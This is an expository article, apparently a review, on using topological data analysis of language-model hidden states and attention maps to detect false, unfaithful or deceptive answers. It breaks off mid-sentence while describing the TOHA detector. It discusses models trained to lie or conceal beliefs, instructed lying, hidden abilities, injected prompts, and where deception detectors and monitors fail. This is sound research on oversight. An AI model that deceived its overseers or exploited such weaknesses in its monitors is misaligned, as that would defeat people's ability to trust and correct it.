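# What topological analysis of model internals reveals about truthfulness and deception

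## Truth, faithfulness, belief and deception as four things to detect

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of data, such as which points form clusters or loops and over what range of distances they last. Since about 2021, researchers have used it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure the shape of the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Some groups report that this shape separates sound answers from invented ones, or a model that hides an ability from one that shows it.

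Much of the interest in reading honesty from a model's internals dates to 2023, when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a small classifier could use a model's internal numbers to tell true statements from false ones. Their title refers to lying, but their data were true and false sentences, and a false sentence may be a lie, a mistake or an accurate copy of a bad source. What a detector picks up depends on which of these its makers labelled, and the labels vary widely between experiments.

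### Hidden states and attention maps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write longer text, the model adds a likely token to the prompt and runs again.

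A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a text of 50 tokens produces 1,600 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers.

Each layer's attention step uses several attention heads in parallel. For every token, a head computes a match score with that token and each earlier one, then rescales the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the New Orleans prompt, the weights for "in" might be 0.1 on "New", 0.6 on "Orleans", 0.1 on "is" and 0.2 on "in" itself, so this head mostly brings over information from "Orleans". The full table of weights, with one row per token, is the head's attention map. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it produces 1,024 maps for a single text. Topological methods summarise the shape of the hidden states or attention maps, often as a barcode, which lists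 the distances at which clusters and loops appear and vanish.

### Probes and how to read their scores

The standard tool for reading hidden states, the linear probe, is simpler. It is a classifier, separate from the model, that computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates and applies a threshold. For a hidden state h, the score is w·h + b, and the researcher fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses logistic regression, a common version that converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. The probe never receives the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

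Probes can distinguish true statements from false ones well under favourable conditions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted the truth of unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. This accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information about the labels, but not that the model uses it. The probe's score for a statement also doesn't measure the model's confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate the cases.

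Topological detectors often feed measurements of shape into a similar classifier, so the same metrics apply to them. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives four false answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five true answers the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

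AUROC needs no threshold, but anyone acting on the scores has to choose one. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four false answers, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five true answers, a false-positive rate of 20%. Avoiding all false alarms requires a threshold above 0.7, which lowers the true-positive rate to 50%. Safety researchers often report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a monitor that checks millions of honest replies cannot flag a fifth of them. Balanced accuracy, another common measure, is the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives not flagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

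These numbers can differ widely. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a linear probe on models that they had trained to lie. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold the team had set on ordinary replies no longer separated them. They also re-ran an earlier study that had reported a true-positive rate of 96% at 1% false positives. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens rather than whole replies. Correcting this lowered the rate to 73.2%.

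### One question, four targets

Suppose a user gives a model a document containing the sentence "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" and asks for the capital. The correct answer is Riyadh. The model might do any of the following.

| Case | Model's belief | Answer | True? | Faithful to the document? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the error | Riyadh | Jeddah | No | Yes | Not by itself |
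| Corrects the error | Riyadh | Riyadh | Yes | No | No |
| Makes an honest mistake | Dammam | Dammam | No | No | No |
| Gives a deliberate wrong answer | Riyadh | Dammam | No | No | Yes |

A statement is *true* if it agrees with the world, and an answer is *faithful* if it agrees with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. "Hallucination" covers failures of both. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts or cannot be verified against them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. They also note that an unsupported addition can be correct. If the model answered "Jeddah, on the Red Sea", then "on the Red Sea" would be true but absent from the document. It would therefore count as a hallucination in a study of faithfulness but not in a study of truth.

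*Belief* is harder to define. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model and set four conditions for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, and coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and its negation get opposite readings. It should also be uniform, meaning that one method of decoding works across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these conditions with linear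 probes. They found that accuracy was strong in large models, that altering the representation reliably changed behaviour, and that coherence was only moderate.

A model may also have no belief about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a class for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, and test it with sentences containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only "true" and "false" classes has to label such sentences as one or the other.

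*Deception* is output that conveys what the model internally represents as false, or that conceals what the model can do. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes with the intent that someone accept it. Such a lie can be true by accident, as when a model wrongly believes the answer is Dammam and says "Riyadh" to mislead the user. Cooney and colleagues require that the statement be false and that the model believe it is false, but they don't require intent. In the copying case, a model that still believes the answer is Riyadh and flatly asserts "Jeddah" would be lying by their definition, even if it aimed only to follow the document.

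Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define deception more narrowly, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its body alone, a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent will think. Only the bluff is strategic deception. A model that has learned to answer wrongly whenever a trigger phrase appears may be closer to the dog than to the poker player.

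The honest mistake and the deliberate wrong answer both give "Dammam" from the same document, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell them apart. This is the main reason to look inside the model. *Truthful AI* (2021) drew the distinction early, saying that developers might be able to build a completely honest system, but that a system that makes many statements will almost certainly get some wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the mistake incompetence and the deliberate answer dishonesty. It adds that honesty has no operational definition where nobody can tell what a model assesses to be true.

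### How labels choose the target

Evaluating any detector requires labelled answers, and the labelling rule determines which of the four targets the detector's score refers to. The simplest rule is exact match with a reference answer. This rule measures truth if the reference is "Riyadh", but it measures faithfulness if the reference comes from the faulty document, because an answer that copies the document's error is then labelled correct.

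A looser rule uses ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in words between the answer and the reference. Many studies call an answer a hallucination if its score is below 0.3. Long answers fail this test more often than short ones, whatever they contain, so the labels partly reflect length, which nobody intended. For example, against the reference "Riyadh", the correct answer "The capital of Saudi Arabia is the city of Riyadh" shares one word out of ten and scores about 0.18, so the rule marks it as a hallucination.

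*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect by scoring the same detectors with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini, a model used to compare meanings. On a set of real search questions answered by the model Mistral, a detector based on perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L and 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the higher one, the drop is 31%. Human annotators then checked 200 answers, a sample chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the annotators was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L.

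A judging model is therefore the better way to label truth, though it has its own conventions. The judge in that study sorted answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, so "I don't know" would have been grouped with "Dammam". Human labels also depend on the instructions, because annotators given only the document label faithfulness, while annotators given an atlas label truth. Neither group can see what the model believes, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that most probes treat human labels as if they were the model's own. For example, people can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model may never have seen the name during training.

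Studies of deception more often use instructed lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong reply as a lie if it follows an instruction to deceive and the model gets the same statement right without that instruction. This comes closer to measuring belief than checking replies against an atlas does, because it considers what the model says in other circumstances. But every lie follows an instruction to lie, so a detector could score well by picking up traces of the instruction in the hidden states without detecting lying itself.

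The rule also assumes that the model keeps its belief when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, which would make the false answer honest. With the more theatrical prompts of the MASK benchmark, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when asked to stop role-playing. The same doubt applies to the faulty document, because a model that has read it may still believe that the capital is Riyadh, or may now believe that it is Jeddah.

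Even careful labels contain plain errors. Cooney and colleagues examined a set of lies that another team had produced by asking hazardous science questions under pressure. Their automated checker disputed the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

### Tests for a claim about truth or deception

A signal can score high on one labelled dataset for many reasons, so it has to pass further tests before anyone can say it tracks truth or deception.

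A detector has to remain accurate after controlling for answer length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, simple statistics of answer length rivalled or beat semantic entropy, an established detector that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings differ. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers into four equal groups by length and computed its detector's AUROC within each. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 across the groups, but fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, where there were only 31 cases and the margin of error was wide. The control is useful but coarse, since answers in the top quarter range from 174 to 854 characters.

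Topic is harder to rule out, because models make most of their errors on obscure subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked models factual questions, then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. A large change meant that the answer drew on learned associations with the subject. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an error of this kind, because Obama and Chicago often occur together. The same association gives the right answer to where he studied. For LLaMA, existing detectors reached AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on such errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association. The second group made up 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, so a detector would score well on the pooled errors even if it mostly detected whether the model was recalling something about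 a familiar subject.

Experiments also need to control for style and wording. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% on common facts once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Studies of instructed lying also need varied prompts. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, so a detector could not rely on one phrase, but every lie still came with a prompt that encouraged lying.

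A signal must also carry over to new data. Moustafa and colleagues tested a logistic probe on several kinds of lie told by one Mistral model. At the deeper of two layers, its AUROC was 0.84 when the model misstated its own identity but 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. In the second set, the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The team fitted another probe to part of that set, using the model's hidden states after a follow-up question, and it reached 0.95. The lies were therefore detectable, but not along the original probe's direction.

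The most informative test separates what a model believes from what it writes. In the Saudi example, a researcher can keep the answer fixed at "Dammam" and compare the honest mistake with the lie. A signal of deception should differ between the two, while a signal of falsehood should stay the same. To test for faithfulness, the researcher can compare the model that copies "Jeddah" with the one that corrects it, provided both hold the same belief.

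All of this requires evidence from outside the detector of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues ask neutral questions about the same fact three times and discard inconsistent answers. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a secret belief about the user's gender and to deny it when asked. They then checked whether the belief affected tasks that never mention gender, such as a French translation in which the past participle must agree with the speaker. The better of their two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases. But they and Smith and colleagues both observe that proving a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose, and those may be the easier ones to catch.

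## Persistent homology and what a barcode records

Whether a barcode can help tell a lie from an honest mistake depends on what it records about a set of hidden states and what it leaves out. A finite set of points has clusters or loops only once someone decides how close two points must be to count as neighbours, and any single cut-off is arbitrary. Persistent homology therefore goes through every cut-off from zero upwards and produces a barcode, which records the range of cut-offs over which each cluster or loop lasts.

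### From points to bars

The input is a point cloud, a set of vectors with a distance between every two of them. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance extended to thousands of coordinates. The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε has an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle wherever three points are all joined by edges, a filled tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on in higher dimensions. Raising ε only adds pieces, so each complex contains all those at smaller scales. Such a nested family is called a filtration.

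At each scale, homology counts connected components (groups of points linked by chains of edges) and loops around holes. It can also count hollow cavities and their higher-dimensional analogues, but most studies of language models don't go beyond loops.

The outline of a filled triangle is a closed path with no hole inside it, so the definition of a loop has to exclude it. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) gives the standard definition, which uses sums of edges where an edge that occurs twice cancels. A cycle is a set of edges that meets every point an even number of times, such as the outline of a polygon. A boundary is a sum of the outlines of filled triangles. Two cycles that differ by a boundary count as the same loop. If Z₁ is the space of cycles and B₁ the space of boundaries, the number of independent loops is β₁ = dim Z₁ − dim B₁, the first Betti number. The number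 of components is β₀.

As ε grows, each feature appears at a threshold b, its birth, and vanishes at a threshold d, its death. A component dies when it merges with another, and a loop dies when filled triangles cover its hole. Each feature contributes one bar [b, d), which includes its birth but not its death, and the bar's length d − b is the feature's persistence. Components give 0-bars and loops give 1-bars.

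### The unit square

The points A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1) and D = (0, 1) are the corners of a square. Its sides have length 1 and its diagonals have length √2, about 1.414.

| Threshold | What enters | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ ε < 1 | Four separate points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ ε < √2 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| ε ≥ √2 | Both diagonals, all four triangles and the tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

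All four sides enter at ε = 1, but it helps to add them one at a time. AB joins two components, so one of them ends. BC and CD each end another. DA connects two points that are already in the same component, so no component ends and a loop forms.

At √2 the diagonals appear, and with them the triangles ABC and ACD. The outlines of these triangles are AB + BC + AC and AC + CD + DA. When we add them, AC occurs twice and cancels, leaving AB + BC + CD + DA, the outline of the square. The loop dies because it is now the boundary of the two triangles together.

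The full barcode has four 0-bars and one 1-bar. Three of the 0-bars run from 0 to 1, and the fourth never ends. The 1-bar runs from 1 to √2. Every point cloud has exactly one 0-bar that never ends, because all the points eventually join into one component.

### Movement and scale

Sliding, turning or reflecting the square changes none of its distances, so the barcode stays the same. Shifting every hidden state by the same vector, however, usually changes a linear probe's scores. Barcodes and probes can therefore disagree without either being faulty. Suppose the hidden states for honest answers form one cloud and those for lies form an exact copy of it some distance away. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly, but their barcodes would be identical. If the cloud for lies instead had the same centre and shape but twice the width, its bars would be twice as long as those for honest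 answers. A linear probe would still have an AUROC of 0.5 if both clouds were symmetric about that centre.

A barcode also depends on the size of the shape. Doubling the square gives sides of 2 and diagonals of 2√2, so three 0-bars end at 2 and the 1-bar runs from 2 to 2√2. Each of these bars doubles in length, although the shape is the same. This matters for language models because hidden-state vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts containing injected instructions in Llama-3-8B. The difference in the average birth of 1-bars was 0.0005 in layer 1 and 18.3 in layer 32. Much of that increase may come from the scale of the vectors rather than from a stronger effect of the attack.

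The ratio of birth to death does not depend on scale. For the square's loop it is 1/√2, about 0.71, at any size, and Fay and colleagues include such ratios among their measurements for this reason. Dividing all distances by a typical distance before computing the barcode would also remove the effect of scale, but it would discard any real difference in spread.

### Summaries of a barcode

Barcodes from different clouds have different numbers of bars, but most classifiers need a list of numbers of fixed length, so researchers convert each barcode into summaries. In the table, m is the number of 0-bars that end, ℓᵢ = dᵢ − bᵢ is the length of bar i, and the sums exclude the 0-bar that never ends.

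| Summary | Formula | Value for the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Mean death of 0-bars | (1/m) Σ dᵢ | 1 |
| Number of 1-bars | Count of loops over all scales | 1 |
| Total persistence | Σ ℓᵢ | 3 for 0-bars, 0.414 for 1-bars |
| Persistent entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σ ℓⱼ | 1.10 for 0-bars, 0 for 1-bars |
| Betti curve | βₖ(t) = number of k-bars with b ≤ t < d | β₀ drops from 4 to 1 at t = 1; β₁ is 1 from 1 to √2 |
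| Persistence image | I(x, y) = Σ w(ℓᵢ) exp(−[(x − bᵢ)² + (y − ℓᵢ)²] / 2σ²) | One blurred spot for the loop, centred at (1, 0.414) |

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is distributed over the bars. Three bars of length 1 have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10. Three bars of lengths 10, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of only 0.11, because the longest bar makes up 98% of the total length. Doubling the length of every bar doesn't change the shares pᵢ, so the entropy stays the same. The number of bars does affect it, because the maximum entropy for n bars is ln n. A difference in entropy between two groups may therefore partly reflect a difference in the number of bars.

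A persistence image places a blurred spot on a grid for each bar, using the bar's birth and length as coordinates. The weight w usually gives long bars more influence, and σ sets the amount of blur. Samaga and colleagues use a 32 by 32 grid, which gives 1,024 numbers, and sample their Betti curves at 32 points. The image keeps much of the information about the bars' births and lengths, whereas entropy reduces the barcode to one value.

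Fay and colleagues describe each barcode with 41 numbers. Thirty-five are the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and three quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of 1-bars. The other six are the total persistence, bar count and entropy for each kind of bar. Many of these numbers are strongly correlated, so the team dropped redundant ones before fitting a classifier, leaving four to nine for each layer of Mistral 7B.

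A common rule of thumb treats long bars as structure and short ones as noise. Counting 1-bars ignores this distinction, because a loop that lasts for a thousandth of a unit adds as much to the count as the largest loop in the data.

### Why 0-bars measure spacing

The deaths of the finite 0-bars are the edge lengths of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points, so these bars can be described more simply, without homology.

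To see why, sort all pairs of points by distance and go through them from the shortest. If the two points lie in different components, keep the edge between them; if earlier edges connect them, skip it. Each kept edge merges two components, so one 0-bar ends at that edge's length. With n points, the procedure keeps n − 1 edges, one for each finite 0-bar, and these form a tree.

No other tree connecting the points is shorter. Suppose the complex has c components at some threshold ε. The procedure has kept exactly n − c edges of length at most ε, because each kept edge merged two components and the skipped edges merged none. Another tree can have at most n − c edges that short, because its edges contain no closed path, so each one reduces the number of components by one, and edges of length at most ε cannot connect points that the complex leaves apart. The procedure's tree therefore has at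 least as many short edges as any other tree at every threshold. Its shortest edge is no longer than the other tree's shortest, its second shortest is no longer than the other's second shortest, and so on, so its total length is minimal.

For three points on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5, the distances are 1, 4 and 5. The procedure keeps the edges of length 1 and 4 and skips the edge of length 5, so the 0-bars die at 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. In general, the total persistence of the 0-bars is the length of the tree, and the mean death is that length divided by n − 1.

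Mean death therefore measures spread by the gaps between neighbouring points rather than by the width of the whole cloud. For example, if two rows of 50 points have gaps of 0.1 within each row, and the nearest points of the two rows are 10 apart, the tree has 98 edges of length 0.1 and one of length 10. The mean death is then 0.2, although the average distance over all pairs is above 5. The mean also falls as more points fill the same region, so comparisons between clouds require equal numbers of points.

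When Fay and colleagues compared ordinary and attacked prompts in Mistral 7B, the mean death of 0-bars was the most important summary in all five layers they examined. A spanning-tree program could compute this mean from the distances alone. In their data, statistics of 0-bars and 1-bars were strongly correlated, so loops may carry some of the same signal. The hallucination detector TOHA applies a related idea to attention graphs, using a spanning forest that connects the answer's tokens to the prompt.

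### Stability and its limits

The main theoretical argument for barcodes is that small errors in the data change them only slightly. Stating this exactly requires a distance between barcodes, such as the bottleneck distance. A matching pairs bars in one barcode with bars in the other, one to one, and may leave some bars unmatched. Each matched pair gets a score equal to the difference in birth or the difference in death, whichever is larger. Each unmatched bar gets a score of half its length, which is how far each end would move if the bar shrank to its midpoint. The bottleneck distance is the smallest value that the largest score can take across all possible matchings.

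Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved a bound for any filtration in which a function f sets the level at which each part of a space enters. If f and g are two such functions on the same space, then, under mild conditions,

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ max |f − g|,

where D(f) and D(g) are the two barcodes and d_B is the bottleneck distance. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, a triangle or tetrahedron enters at the length of its longest edge. If no distance between two points changes by more than η, then no piece enters more than η earlier or later, and the bottleneck distance is at most η. If every point moves by at most δ, distances change by at most 2δ, and so does the barcode. A more general version, which *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) states, also covers clouds with different numbers of points.

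Moving corner A of the unit square from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0) illustrates the bound. AB grows to 1.1 and AD to about 1.005, while the diagonal BD stays at √2. The 0-bars now end at 1, 1 and 1.005, and the 1-bar runs from 1.1 to √2. Neither the distances between corners nor the endpoints of the bars changed by more than 0.1.

A single stray point can change the barcode far more. Suppose a fifth point is added at the centre of the original square, about 0.71 from each corner. All five points join at 0.71, and when each side enters at 1, the triangle between that side and the centre enters at the same moment, so the loop never forms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new point is far from all the old ones, which makes the bound large.

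The theorem covers the barcode but not every number computed from it. Two equilateral triangles with sides of 1, joined along an edge, form a rhombus with no 1-bar. If the shared edge grows to 1.01 while the other four stay at 1, a loop appears at 1 and vanishes at 1.01. The barcode has barely changed in bottleneck distance, but the number of 1-bars has risen from zero to one. In a cloud of thousands of points, tiny movements could add or remove many such loops. Fay and colleagues cite the theorem when they call persistent homology provably robust to noise, but the number of 1-bars, one of their two most influential summaries, has no such guarantee. Mean death is guaranteed to change by at most η if the number of points stays fixed. For sums over many bars, *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets* (2022) reports a related bound by Skraba and Turner, which uses a distance between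 clouds that also sums contributions from many points instead of taking the largest.

A more serious limit is that a threshold set on one topic or dataset may not work on another. Suppose the tokens of correct answers to geography questions have a mean death of 10 and those of wrong answers have a mean death of 12, so a detector flags anything above 11. If medical questions spread all tokens out by 30%, correct medical answers will have a mean death of 13 and the detector will flag them all. The stability theorem allows this because the distances have changed by a large amount, which makes the bound large too. The theorem guarantees that slightly different hidden states give similar barcodes, but truthful answers on two subjects may not have similar hidden states.

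Similar barcodes also don't imply similar shapes, as Cohen-Steiner and colleagues note. Four points in a row with gaps of 1 give no loops and three 0-bars that end at 1. A centre point with three others spaced evenly around it at distance 1 gives the same barcode. Two groups of answers may therefore differ in shape but have the same barcode.

### Zigzag persistence

Ordinary persistent homology needs a nested family, in which nothing ever leaves. Attention maps from successive layers don't form one, because two tokens may have a strong link in layer 5 and none in layer 6. Carlsson and de Silva (2008), in *Zigzag Persistence*, removed the requirement by allowing each step to add pieces or to take them away. One way to build such a sequence from two graphs G₁ and G₂ is to put their union between them:

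G₁ ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊇ G₂.

For example, a graph on four tokens A, B, C and D might have the edges AB, BC, CD and DA in layer 1, which form one loop. In layer 2, AC replaces DA, so the only loop is ABC. The graphs have no filled triangles, so every closed path counts as a loop, and the number of independent loops is the number of edges minus the number of points plus the number of components. That gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 loop in each layer. The union of the two graphs has five edges, which gives 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 loops.

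The two layers have the same counts, but the zigzag barcode shows a change between them. With the three graphs numbered 1, 2 and 3, it has one bar [1, 2] for the loop ABCD, which vanishes when DA is removed, and one bar [2, 3] for the loop ABC, which appears when AC is added. If layer 2 had kept all four original edges, the barcode would have had a single bar [1, 3]. The method thus distinguishes a loop that survives from one that another loop replaces. HalluZig, Samaga and colleagues' detector, links the attention graphs of successive layers in this way.

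A theorem that Peter Gabriel proved in 1972 implies that every such sequence has exactly one barcode. By convention, a zigzag bar includes both its ends, because additions and removals are treated alike. Its length is a number of steps in the sequence, not a distance.

In a zigzag, a cycle can go around a hole in every complex without the barcode having a bar that spans them all. Suppose a middle complex contains two separate loops, p and q. The complex before it has the same edges plus triangles that cover q, and the complex after it has the same edges plus triangles that cover p. The combined cycle p + q goes around a hole in all three complexes, but the barcode has the bars [1, 2] for p and [2, 3] for q. Carlsson and de Silva warn against counting p + q as a lasting feature, because the loop that survives on one side is unrelated to the loop that survives on the other.

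Small changes in attention weights can also change the barcode substantially when graphs keep only edges above a cut-off. If one edge of a long-lasting loop falls just below the cut-off in a single layer, the loop breaks there and one long bar may become two short ones. Samaga and colleagues, however, expect minor changes in the weights to change the barcode only slightly.

### One text or many

A single hidden state is one point, and its barcode is a single 0-bar that starts at 0 and never ends. Every single vector has this same barcode, whether it comes from a lie or an honest answer. Unlike a linear probe, which can score one hidden state, a topological detector therefore needs a cloud of points, and what it can detect depends on which points are chosen.

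The points can be the tokens of a single text. A text of 50 tokens gives 50 points in each layer, or 50 points for each attention head if the distances come from attention weights. Snopov and Golubinsky (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, used attention weights to look for security flaws in C code. The weight from one token to another can differ from the weight in the other direction, so they kept the larger of the two for each pair, then computed a barcode for every head. Each piece of code had its own barcodes, so a classifier could judge it individually. A detector of this kind can flag a particular answer as false or unsupported.

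The size of a token cloud depends on the length of the text. A text of 50 tokens has 49 finite 0-bars, and one of 200 tokens has 199. Longer texts therefore tend to have larger total persistence, and their entropy can reach a higher maximum. If false answers in a dataset are longer than true ones, these summaries may separate the two by length alone.

The other option is to take one vector from each of many texts. Fay and colleagues use the hidden state of the last token in each prompt and put 4,096 prompts in each cloud. A longer prompt therefore doesn't add points, although its length may still affect where its vector lies. Each barcode describes a whole group, so the classifier's perfect accuracy is for distinguishing groups of 4,096 ordinary prompts from groups of 4,096 attacked ones. Such a method might show that a model is in a different state during an evaluation, but it can't by itself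 identify a single dishonest reply among thousands. The choice of prompts also affects the barcode, since vectors from prompts on many subjects will probably be more spread out than vectors from prompts on one subject, whether or not the model is honest.

Fay and colleagues also build a cloud from the last token alone. They plot the value of each coordinate in one layer against its value in another, which turns two vectors of 4,096 numbers into 4,096 points in a plane. This cloud shows how the model changes the vector between the two layers, not how tokens or texts lie relative to one another.

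### Computing cost

The computation a barcode requires depends on the number of points and on how many dimensions of holes it covers. A full Vietoris–Rips complex on n points can have nearly 2ⁿ pieces, too many to compute even for a modest point cloud. Computing bars only up to loops requires just points, edges and triangles, but 4,096 points still have about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion possible triangles. Specialised programs avoid storing most of them. The 0-bars can be computed from the pairs alone, because they depend only on a spanning tree, which contains no triangles.

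Fay and colleagues used such a program, Ripser++, on Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Each barcode of 4,096 points took about 37 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of memory. They computed 128 barcodes per layer, eight at a time on four processors, in about 10 minutes. Five layers took about 50 minutes per model, and six models took about five hours.

Even so, they could not compute one barcode for their whole dataset of more than 62,000 examples, so they used random subsamples. Under mild assumptions, as samples grow, their barcodes approach the barcode of the population they were drawn from, though this again applies to a single population and not to a new dataset. In practice, smaller samples were often enough. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, 30 subsamples of only 100 prompts from each group allowed perfect classification.

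Token clouds are much smaller. A text of 50 tokens has only 19,600 possible triangles, but a detector that uses every attention head of Llama-3-8B needs 1,024 barcodes per text. The number of triangles grows with the cube of the text's length, reaching about 551,000 at 150 tokens. Snopov and Golubinsky limited their experiments to code samples under 150 tokens because of computing constraints. Plain graphs need even less computation because they contain no triangles, and Samaga and colleagues cite an algorithm that computes zigzag barcodes for graphs in time nearly proportional to the size of the input.

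## Attention graphs and faithfulness to a source text

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) were the first to compute the topology of attention maps, which they did to try to recognise machine-written text. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, they collected human writing and text from the early language models GPT-2 and GROVER, cut each sample to 128 tokens and ran it through BERT, an older model that processes a whole text at once. They turned every head's attention map into a graph whose nodes are tokens, and counted its components, loops and edges at several cut-offs. They also summarised the barcodes and measured each map's distance to common patterns, such as every token attending to the one before it.

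A logistic regression on all these features identified machine-written samples with 87.7% accuracy for web text, 63.6% for news and 61.1% for product reviews, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining BERT itself for the task gave 88.7%, 62.9% and 60.1%. A single feature, the total length of the 0-bars in the attention graphs, reached 82% on web text. Attention weight was more evenly spread in machine-written text than in human writing, where it was concentrated on the edges of the spanning tree.

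Kushnareva and colleagues then found that their features preserve information about a sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical structure, but lose most of the information about its meaning. The length of 0-bars can therefore separate two kinds of text very well without depending on what either text means. Anyone who wants to use similar measurements to detect hallucinations has to explain why the structure of attention should depend on whether an answer is supported.

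### How TOHA measures distance from the prompt

Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, offer an explanation for one setting, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. A supported answer takes its content from the prompt, so its tokens should have strong links to prompt tokens. Those links should be weaker when the answer includes invented material. Their detector, TOHA, measures how loosely the answer is attached to the prompt. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues published a revised version, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, in July 2026.

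TOHA works on one attention head at a time. It converts each attention weight w into a distance 1 − w, so that strongly linked tokens are close together, and then sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero. The prompt is therefore a single component at threshold 0, while each answer token starts as a separate component. As the threshold rises, the answer tokens join the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, and each merger ends one 0-bar.

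Just as the 0-bars of a point cloud match the edges of its spanning tree, these bars match the edges of a minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of edges that links every answer token to the prompt. The total length of the forest is the divergence between answer and prompt. Longer answers have more edges, so TOHA divides by the number of answer tokens:

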